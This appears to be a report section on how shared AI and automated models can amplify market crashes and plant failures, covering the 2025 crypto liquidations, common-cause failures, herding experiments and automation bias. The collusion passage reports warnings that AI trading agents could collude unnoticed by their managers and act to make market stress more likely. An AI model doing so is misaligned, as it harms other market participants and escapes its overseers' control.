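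### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Forced automatic selling was more important in the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025. Many traders held perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can borrow heavily to buy these contracts but must post collateral. If the collateral becomes too small, the exchange's software liquidates the position, closing it at whatever price the market offers. This software follows fixed rules and does not need AI.

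According to the investment firm Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, President Trump triggered the crash at 20:50 UTC with a post threatening 100% tariffs on China. By 21:20, bitcoin was down by about 10% on the day and ether, the second-largest coin, by about 13%. Liquidations added to the selling. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes on the exchange Hyperliquid, which left $304.5 million of losses that the traders' collateral did not cover. Exchanges also closed other traders' profitable positions to limit such losses.

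The total is uncertain. Weiss (2025), in *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*, gives the usual figure of $19 billion, while Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* reports just over $5 billion for the day. The gap may come from differences in which exchanges and trades were counted. Researchers can't easily check this because Binance, one of the exchanges with the largest liquidations, no longer publishes detailed liquidation records (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026).

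Wrong price inputs did play a part at Binance. The exchange valued collateral at its own market prices, even when other exchanges had more buyers and sellers, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. Prices of three tokens on Binance fell far below the assets they were meant to follow. USDe is designed to stay at one dollar, while WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of ether and another coin, SOL. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* gives the lowest prices, in a token worth about a dollar:

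| Collateral | Lowest price on Binance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| USDe | 0.65 | Target of 1 |
| WBETH | 430.65 | Ether's low of 3,435 |
| BNSOL | 34.90 | SOL's low of 168.79 |

At its lowest, WBETH traded at about an eighth of the price of ether. A trader whose WBETH was really worth $80,000 would have appeared to have about $10,000 of collateral. If the position required $40,000, the software would have closed it even though the trader had twice the required collateral. Days earlier, Binance had announced a change to how it valued WBETH and BNSOL that would have reduced this problem.

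These false prices probably did not start the crash. Binance's records show that the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 and that the three tokens fell severely after 21:36, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Binance has an interest in that timing, but Galaxy also reported that bitcoin and ether fell heavily before USDe began to slip. The tokens' collapse could still have caused further liquidations. Binance compensated customers who had used the tokens as collateral and suffered losses between 21:36 and 22:16 (The Block, 2025).

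Technical failures may have deepened the main fall. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) acknowledges that parts of its platform failed briefly after 21:18, about two minutes before the low. Haseeb Qureshi, a crypto investor quoted by The Defiant, said that Binance's problems prevented trading firms from moving their holdings between exchanges. Fewer buyers would have meant a higher *g*. But *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot fully audit what Binance did, whereas Hyperliquid publishes enough data to reconstruct its forced closures.

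*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the spread of liquidations as subcritical, which roughly corresponds to *g* below 1. If so, liquidations enlarged the fall but would not have kept it going indefinitely. The evidence is limited because the detailed trading records begin in May 2025 and cover only one of the study's seven crashes, the one in October.

*Slippage-at-Risk* argues that the thin order books behind the Hyperliquid losses were visible in advance. Warning of the crash itself would have been harder. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and five of the seven crypto crashes showed a sign of this in their prices. The October 2025 crash did not, so an alarm relying on this sign would have missed it.

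### When automated traders dampen a fall

Automated traders can also reduce feedback. If forced selling pushes a share's price too low, a model that correctly estimates what the share is worth will identify the bargain, and its owner can buy. Suppose forced sales alone would make *g* 0.8 and these purchases lower *g* by 0.3, to 0.5. A 2% shock then grows to 4% instead of 10%.

The Flash Crash provides some evidence for this. Kirilenko and colleagues found that both high-frequency traders and slower market makers increased their holdings as prices fell. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause. But together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the large seller wanted to sell 75,000. Other traders absorbed most of the remaining imbalance, probably while selling shares, which would have moved part of the selling pressure to the stock market.

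Whether an accurate forecast dampens a fall also depends on its time horizon. High-frequency traders were good at anticipating very short moves. On the three days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after these traders bought and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. Their holdings also tended to rise and fall with prices. A trader who correctly predicts another minute of forced selling has a reason to sell first, which makes the fall steeper. One who correctly predicts a recovery by the next day has a reason to buy, but needs enough money to survive further losses until then. The CFTC and SEC suggested that prices in 2010 may have moved too fast for enough longer-term investors to step in.

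## Shared models and simultaneous failures

An automated trader can slow a fall in prices only if its forecast differs from those of the traders who are selling. If every firm used the same model, they would all try to sell at the same moment and find no buyers. Reactor designers also rely on independent readings, measuring the same pressure with several instruments so that one false reading does not decide whether the reactor shuts down.

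A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Herding occurs when many market participants trade in the same direction because they follow each other or the same signals. Both can turn a small error into a disaster because people have wrongly assumed that errors are independent.

### The beta factor

Suppose a protection system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

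Engineers can allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the chance that a channel fails and β the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other channel, such as a flood or a mistake in a calibration procedure. The chance that both fail is then approximately

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]².

When *Q* is 1/1,000 and β is 0.1, shared causes add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of system failure, and coincidence adds less than 1 in a million. The total is about 100 times the probability given by simple multiplication.

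| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third channel of the same kind would help little. If the shared causes disable that one too, all three still fail together about once in 10,000 demands, whereas three independent channels would do so once in a billion. Engineers gain much more by giving one channel a different design, power supply or kind of sensor.

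Joint failures are too rare to give a good estimate of β. Suppose a plant has recorded 50 channel failures, and the other channel worked every time. A β of nearly 6% would still produce such a record about one time in 20. At that value, both channels would fail together about once in 17,000 demands.

Separate development does not guarantee independent errors either, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two teams build prediction models without sharing data or code, and each model is wrong in one case in 1,000. If all the errors fall in the hardest 1% of cases, each model is wrong in a tenth of those. Both are then wrong in 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of all cases, or one in 10,000, as if a tenth of their failures had a common cause. Severe accidents are probably hard cases, since no team has much data on them. If both teams train their models on the same accident simulator, the models will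 also share all of the simulator's errors.

### The recirculation pumps at Browns Ferry

In August 2006, Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama lost both of its recirculation pumps, which push water through the core of a boiling water reactor. Each pump had its own controller, but both controllers were on the same computer network, and network traffic disabled both at once. Operators then shut the reactor down by hand. The controllers used no AI and made no forecasts.

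Ordinary wear would rarely have stopped both pumps on the same day, but for this kind of network fault, β was close to 1. A single β for the pumps averages over all causes, so it can look acceptable even when one cause almost always disables both.

The operators could still stop the chain reaction because inserting the control rods did not depend on the pumps. Losing the pumps also lowers the power in this type of reactor. When water moves more slowly through the core, more of it boils, and the extra steam weakens the chain reaction.

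If several nuclear plants use the same AI system, one error could affect them all at once. Suppose 20 plants use models to find faulty valves, and each model has a 5% chance of missing a new type of defect. On average, one plant misses it, whether or not the plants share a model. If the models err independently, at least one plant will almost certainly find the defect and can warn the others, but if all 20 plants use the same model, there is a 5% chance that none finds it.

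A shared model also has advantages, because its supplier can learn from faults at every plant and, once someone finds an error, correct it everywhere at once. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to sell one product to as many plants as possible, as Atomic Canyon is doing with its document assistant. Plants that buy the same tool could keep some independence by having engineers inspect a sample of the valves that the model classifies as healthy.

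### August 2007

In August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds lost large sums within a few days, although the wider stock market had not crashed. These funds used statistical models, mostly simpler than today's machine learning, to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against.

The usual explanation is that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Its trades moved prices against other funds whose models had chosen similar shares, and some of those funds then cut their positions. Outsiders had to infer this because hedge funds keep their holdings secret. But many of the prices soon recovered, which fits forced selling better than it fits bad news about the companies.

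The funds could have thought they were safe because their positions offset each other when the whole market moved. Suppose a fund with $25 million of its own money buys $100 million of shares that its model favours and bets $100 million against others. If the whole market falls by 10%, the fund loses $10 million on the favoured shares and gains $10 million on the others. But if another fund with the same positions closes them, it sells the favoured shares and buys back the others. If this pushes the favoured shares down by 3% and the others up by 3%, the first fund loses $6 million, or 24% of its own money.

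The model's forecasts about the companies may have been right. The mistake, as with portfolio insurance in 1987, was to estimate risk as if no other fund would make the same trades.

### When correct forecasts are also dangerous

Adding more traders does not remove a shared error, just as a third channel does little against a shared cause. Suppose *n* traders estimate what a share is worth, their errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average error is

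σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 100 traders estimate a price and their errors have a standard deviation of $10, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about $1 when the errors are independent. When the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about $5.50, and even a million traders would hardly reduce that error.

Reactors and markets differ when the shared answer is right. If coolant pressure is really too high, every channel of the protection system should act at once. In a market, even correct forecasts can do harm if everyone acts on them together. A thousand funds may all be right that a share is 5% too expensive, but if they all sell in the same minute, they may push its price far below its value.

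One fund's sales can also lead other funds to sell, whereas the pump failure at Browns Ferry did not make pumps fail at other plants.

Engineers can also find the shared cause more easily, because they can trace which controllers use the same network or power supply. A fund manager can't see which other funds use the same model, and has little reason to pay for a less accurate one just to be different. The manager would bear the whole cost, while the rest of the market would share the benefit.

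### Shared models, data and suppliers

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes several ways AI could lead firms to take similar positions. Firms might buy the same few models or download the same open-source ones. They might also fit their own models to the same data, or arrive at very similar designs. A firm that builds its own model avoids relying on one supplier but may still use the same data and methods as its competitors.

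The report comes from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. The committee's main concern about trading is that funds holding similar positions with borrowed money could have to sell at the same time. In lending, if many banks use the same open-source component and it contains an unnoticed bias, they could all underestimate the same risk and make the same bad loans. The committee compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced risk.

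A report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, explains why conventional stress tests could miss this (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*). Those tests often track what banks owe each other, so two banks that have never lent to each other will look unconnected, even if the same error in the same model would hurt both.

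Cecchetti and colleagues list 11 existing features of AI and consider which of five sources of systemic risk each could worsen. In their expert judgement, the use of similar models could worsen four of the five, and so could dependence on a few suppliers. They do not estimate the size of any of the risks.

Similar models are an old problem, as the same report acknowledges. Financiers learn from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. AI could make models more similar because very few companies can afford to develop the largest ones. Thousands of companies already use AI from a small number of providers, so two tools that a bank buys from different vendors may run on the same underlying model.

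Open-source models reduce dependence on a supplier, but they don't make errors independent if everyone downloads the same one.

Correcting a shared model can cause a shock. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that institutions may react abruptly when they learn that a model is faulty, and cite research showing that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person. Suppose 50 lenders use the same model to value collateral, and its supplier announces that the model has underestimated possible losses. If all 50 demand more collateral that day, they could cause the forced sales that a better model was meant to prevent.

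A supplier can also fail outright. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. The update was conventional software, but a bank that relied on an outside AI model for urgent payments could be disrupted in the same way if its supplier failed. An outage is obvious at once, unlike a shared forecasting error, which may stay hidden for years.

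Some evidence also suggests that the danger is not immediate. Trading firms and hedge funds told the Bank of England that they mostly develop their models in-house and that their experiments had not found one technique that generally beats the others. That should keep their strategies somewhat different. AI could also reduce correlation by helping investment managers offer more customised portfolios, and better risk management could mean that fewer funds have to sell in a crisis. However, the Bank's analysis does not measure how similar firms' models or positions are, so it can't show whether AI makes their behaviour more or less correlated overall.

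The committee returned to the subject in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it warned that increasingly autonomous AI could worsen volatility and liquidity shortages, and examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. The warning is mainly about future use, because few British firms had given agents broad autonomy by the summer of 2026.

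### Do language models follow the crowd?

The best experimental evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino tested 32 financial professionals in London. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

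The experiment has one asset, which will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Its price starts at 50. Each round works as follows:

1. Every trader sees the price and all past trades.
2. Each trader chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing after a white signal, and makes the same choice for a blue one. White suggests that the asset is worth 100 and blue that it is worth 0, and each signal is right 70% of the time.
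3. A computer picks one trader, reveals that trader's signal and carries out the chosen action.
4. The price changes to reflect what the trade suggests about the asset's value.

A trader herds by ignoring the private signal and doing what most earlier traders did.

In one version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so herding is never profitable. Suppose the asset is worth either 0 or 100, and earlier trades have raised the probability of 100 to 70%, so the price is 70. A white signal raises a trader's estimate to about 84, while a blue one lowers it to 50, so the trader should buy after white and sell after blue.

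In another version, the price adjusts slowly because the rule that sets it allows for an 85% chance that there has been no news about the asset. Traders who receive a signal know there has been news, so they can learn more from past trades than the price reflects. Following the crowd can then be profitable.

The table compares the professionals' decisions with the average for the four models. Most of the professionals' remaining decisions were to do nothing, regardless of the signal.

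| Decision | People, full adjustment | AI, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | AI, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, did nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee had to estimate how often people herded, because the 2009 paper did not report enough detail to calculate it. The AI figures are also averages across models that behaved very differently. With full adjustment, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%.

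The models avoided herding largely because they ignored useful information from earlier trades. In one round where prices adjusted slowly, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. A trader with a blue signal should still have valued the asset at 83 and bought it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated a value of 30 from the signal alone and sold. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been the most profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions, but they never chose it.

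A firm that wanted higher profits would try to correct the low rate of herding. When the researchers told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. The low rate of herding therefore depends on how firms instruct their models. Because the instructions supplied the answer, the result does not show that the models could have worked out when to herd themselves.

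The models also behaved like people in some ways. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed both signals in 98.5% of decisions. When the researchers reversed the colours, the share fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. A confusing label in a real data feed could mislead every firm that used these models.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied. That follows only if the information differs from firm to firm. In the experiment, each trader's signal is wrong independently of the others. If 100 traders each followed such a signal, and each signal was right 70% of the time, a majority would be wrong at once less than one time in 10,000. If they all used one model to read the same news article, and its reading was also right 70% of the time, all 100 would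 be wrong at once 30% of the time. The traders would not be imitating each other, so a test for imitation would not detect these shared errors.

The experiment is also small, with one asset and eight trading periods in each round, and all four models are old by late 2026. Other research partly supports the main result. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that markets of language models behave differently from human ones. Hansen and Lee report that a 2025 study by Muntoni found steadier prices among AI traders than among people, but that its results changed with the models' settings and instructions.

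### Algorithms that learn to run or collude

Trading algorithms that learn by trial and error may be more prone to act together than language models are. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated mutual fund investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. Some investors were language models, and others used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards.

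All the Q-learning investors withdrew their money, even when the fund's investments were strong. The language models never withdrew when the investments were strong, but they were hard to predict when the investments were middling. The researchers attribute the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience and so never discovers that it is usually good.

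In basic Q-learning, an algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after trying the action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Suppose that staying in the fund pays 10 in normal times and −20 in a run, while withdrawing always pays 2. An algorithm starts with an estimate of 5 for staying, and α is 0.5. After one run, the estimate falls to −7.5, so the algorithm withdraws from then on. Early in training, when all the algorithms are choosing at random, runs may be common, and many of them can learn this lesson at about the same time. They need no shared data and no communication, only the same way of learning.

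This simulation is simplified, and a real fund would probably test an algorithm on past data before using it. But it shows that many separately trained algorithms can still behave alike.

Algorithms may also learn to collude, coordinating at other traders' expense. Hansen and Lee cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on this possibility and distinguish collusion from herding, where traders imitate each other without coordinating.

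Trading algorithms could collude without any agreement. In a simplified example, two algorithms detect that a share is underpriced. If both buy slowly, each earns $100,000 a day. If only one buys quickly, it earns $140,000 and the other earns $40,000. If both buy quickly, they push the price up and earn only $60,000 each. On a single day, buying quickly is more profitable whatever the other algorithm does. But if each responds to fast buying by buying quickly for the next week, the one that started it earns $40,000 more on the first day and then $40,000 less each day that week than if both had kept buying slowly. By trial and error, both could learn to buy slowly.

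The price would then take longer to reflect their information. The arrangement could also break down suddenly if both algorithms misclassified an unrelated price jump as fast buying by the other and changed their behaviour together. Real markets have many more traders and much more random movement, which should make this kind of coordination harder to learn and sustain.

The Bank of England's 2025 report warns that AI models could collude without their managers intending or noticing it. It adds that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion by AI trading agents.

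### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market that could test the effect of shared models more directly. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the work in June.

In the simulation, language models will manage investment portfolios, and the researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They plan to study how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, they also want to find out what makes the models' decisions correlated and whether that correlation amplifies market stress. In June, Breeden described the work as an experiment to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding. The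 announcement described these plans but gave no results.

Researchers could test whether shared models make market falls worse by giving the same news to 100 simulated funds and varying only how many different models the funds use. If prices fell much further with one model than with ten, that would be good evidence that shared models contribute. If the results were similar, the shared news or the funds' borrowing limits would be a more likely cause of the fall.

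Leakage of past market outcomes into training data could make even a well-designed simulation understate the risk. In a test based on August 2007, an agent may buy because its training data include the later recovery in prices. It would have no such information in a new kind of crisis.

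## People checking a model's advice

Banks and nuclear plants usually have a person check an AI prediction before it leads to any action that could do serious harm. In the invented figures used earlier, reviewers stopped 19 of every 20 harmful decisions, which made a disaster 20 times less likely. Reviewers who approve everything would not reduce the risk.

A reviewer needs five things to catch a wrong recommendation:

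1. Enough time to examine it before it takes effect.
2. Information that does not depend on the model or on the sensors that feed it.
3. The skill to judge whether the recommendation makes sense.
4. The authority to overrule it, even when that is expensive.
5. A reason to look for errors.

Meeting four of the five conditions may not be enough. An engineer with a week to spare and full authority to stop a pump still cannot catch a false temperature reading if the pump has only one thermometer. Authority can also achieve less than people expect. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep the final decision while the system changes what she pays attention to and how confident and responsible she feels.

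### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake this bias causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

People become complacent over time, monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. An engineer who sees a worrying vibration reading but still accepts the model's prediction that the pump is working properly shows automation bias. If she stops taking the reading because the model has been right all year, she has become complacent.

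Too much distrust can do as much harm as too much trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people often stop using automation because of false alarms. If 99 in 100 alarms are false, as in the earlier example, an operator may learn to ignore even a good detector.

AI makes it harder for people to know how much to trust a system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions. Many AI systems, however, give little information about how they reach an answer. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews* warns that operators who misjudge the reliability of automation may also misjudge their own performance.

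Some complacency is a reasonable response to a better model. Suppose a model gives one wrong maintenance recommendation in 200, a check costs $100 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each error that gets through costs $50,000. A check saves $200 on average, so it is worth doing. If developers cut the model's error rate to one in 1,000, a check saves only $40, and the plant has a financial reason to stop checking. If it stops, one recommendation in 1,000 will be an error that gets through, the same rate as before the improvement, when reviewers checked the recommendations.

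The plant's operator may be content with this result because skipping the checks saved money, even if people outside the plant would bear some of the loss.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 involved conventional instruments and no AI. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened. The reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

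A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. The operators saw that the light was off and believed the valve was shut.

Other readings seemed to fit this picture. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have suggested a leak, but the valve had leaked slightly before the accident and the operators were used to high temperatures there. The water level was also rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water towards the open valve. The operators thought the system had too much water. They had no gauge for the level in the reactor vessel, and their training had stressed the danger of letting the pressuriser fill up. When emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut back the flow. Much of the core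 melted, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

The operators had more than two hours to find the leak and were free to close a backup valve. Low pressure in the cooling system contradicted their first explanation, but many alarms were distracting them. They finally closed the valve, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift and had not spent the night working from that explanation.

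An AI diagnosis that relied on the same light might have repeated the operators' mistake, which would have made them more confident. But an AI tool like NIVA, which searches for similar events at other plants, might have found a 1977 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A similar valve had stuck open there, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

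### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, did not use AI. It had failed without any sign on the operators' screens, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw the regional grid, should have been an independent check. It used a state estimator, a program that infers the voltages across a grid, *x*, by making this sum as small as possible:

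Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²

Here *z*ᵢ is a measurement, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what that measurement should be if the voltages are *x*, and σᵢ is its typical error. The calculation of *h*ᵢ(*x*) depends on which power lines are in service. That day the program had the wrong status for one line, so no set of voltages fitted the measurements well. Staff corrected the problem, but they had switched off the program's automatic runs and forgot to switch them back on.

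Meanwhile, several FirstEnergy lines sagged into overgrown trees and failed. Other grid operators phoned FirstEnergy about unusual readings. These calls were independent evidence of a problem, but FirstEnergy's operators gave more weight to their alarm screen, which showed no alarms.

This was an error of omission, and it could happen with any AI system that watches for faults. If the system stops working, its screen may look the same as when the plant is healthy. One inexpensive remedy is to send a test signal through the alarm system every minute and have a separate device sound an alarm if the signal does not arrive.

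### Experiments in control rooms

Few experiments on nuclear plant operation seem to have given people AI advice that is sometimes wrong. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, still lists integrating models effectively with operators as a key challenge.

Older experiments mostly tested whether good advice helps. At Norway's Halden laboratory in 1991, a program based on hand-written rules improved operators' diagnoses on a full reactor simulator, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a program that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal condition at a nuclear plant. It reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

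Halden has since begun to study what happens when automation misleads people. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes simulator tests in which automatic systems hide equipment faults or work against each other. Each operator works alone, so the tests leave out the colleagues who might notice a mistake in a real control room. Skraaning explains the purpose and method but gives no results.

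The closest studies of AI support use a simulated formaldehyde factory. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used data from 47 participants to compare people with and without an AI system that recommended actions. The system improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers also saw a risk that people could rely on it too much and understand less of what was happening in the plant.

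Filtering alarms, a simpler kind of support, can also help. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of factory to compare 22 people who saw every alarm with 23 whose software filtered out the less important ones. Most participants were chemical engineering students. The filter made little difference in two scenarios with few alarms. In a third, with a flood of alarms, fewer people in the filtered group let the reactor reach its high-temperature alarm. Such a filter might have helped at Three Mile Island if it did not hide the important reading.

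### How often people follow wrong advice

Medicine has better measurements of how people respond to a model's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing AI advice. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so at this threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good.

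In the study, experts abandoned a correct answer after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, an automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate is higher when only cases with wrong advice are counted. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a fifth of cases, for example, the rate among those would be about a third. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the resulting estimates less accurate.

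Comparable experiments on traders and lenders are hard to find, so the best evidence on financial decisions comes from other tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy in an identification task. The public switched their answers to follow wrong advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If bank staff behaved the same way, they would ignore correct warnings more often than they acted on wrong ones.

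The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A loan officer faces the same imbalance in effort if accepting a model's decision takes one click but overruling it requires writing a page.

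Professionals with a stake in the outcome may be better at checking a model's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome. However, a stake can also give people a reason not to check. Traders and risk staff at JPMorgan had plenty at stake in 2012, and they argued for risk measures that gave lower numbers.

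### Explanations and displays of doubt

Many developers hope that a model's explanation will help people spot its mistakes. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed faults with an AI assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. They performed better when it explained its recommendations, but they also trusted it more, which is dangerous if the assistant is often wrong.

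Fluent text seems particularly likely to make people trust a model too much. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. The most useful explanation combined text with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model, probably because participants could compare the map with the X-ray.

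Stein recounts an experiment with clinicians from 13 American states in which explanations did little to offset the harm from a biased AI model. Accurate AI raised the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research that may explain why the results vary. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. An engineer can check a bearing diagnosis that points to one unusual vibration reading by measuring the vibration again, but a price forecast based on thousands of small patterns is not much easier to check than to work out. The research also found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision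 before seeing it.

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports that telling people where a model is weak also helps. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosing spacecraft faults performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and more detailed explanations helped most in those cases. But showing a model's uncertainty is useful only to the extent that the model is well calibrated. After a distribution shift, a model may show 95% confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and an operator who has learned to check only low-confidence cases will accept it.

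### When the person makes the answer worse

People make mistakes without AI too. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system correctly started the emergency cooling, but the operators overrode it. Good advice can greatly reduce such errors. Stein cites a trial in which help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy on chest pain cases from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

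The benefit from accurate AI can outweigh the damage from biased AI. Based on the figures from the 13-state experiment, an assistant that was biased in less than about 20 to 28% of cases and accurate in the rest would still raise average accuracy. However, that average counts every mistake equally.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* adds that the early studies of pilots and radiologists used faulty systems, and that today's are much better. As models improve, the reviewer's own errors matter more. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. The final error rate is

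*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the model is wrong in 4% of cases, the reviewer corrects half of those errors, and she would be wrong in 10% of cases on her own.

| Right answers wrongly changed (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 6.8% |

In every row, the person and the model together do better than the person alone. But once she changes more than about 2% of the model's right answers, they do worse than the model alone. If the model's error rate fell to 1%, she could change only about 0.5% of them before her review did more harm than good.

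This is a good argument for letting a model decide routine cases when all three rates have been measured. It is much weaker for reactor accidents and market crashes, because there are too few real cases to measure *e*.

### Weeks, minutes and milliseconds

People have the best chance of catching a model's errors when its advice is about maintenance. An engineer usually has days or weeks to measure a pump's vibration again or open a valve that the model rated healthy. Software can make these checks easier. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* describes VIPER, a tool that was developed with the American utility PSEG and lets staff ask about a diagnosis, the data behind it and the model's confidence.

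When work is slow, people often have nothing to prompt them to look for errors. Stein warns that reviewers may come to treat the lack of a warning from an AI system as evidence that nothing is wrong, lose skills they no longer practise and assume that a colleague has already checked. Adding reviewers may not solve this, since in one experiment teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but following a procedure did not have the same effect.

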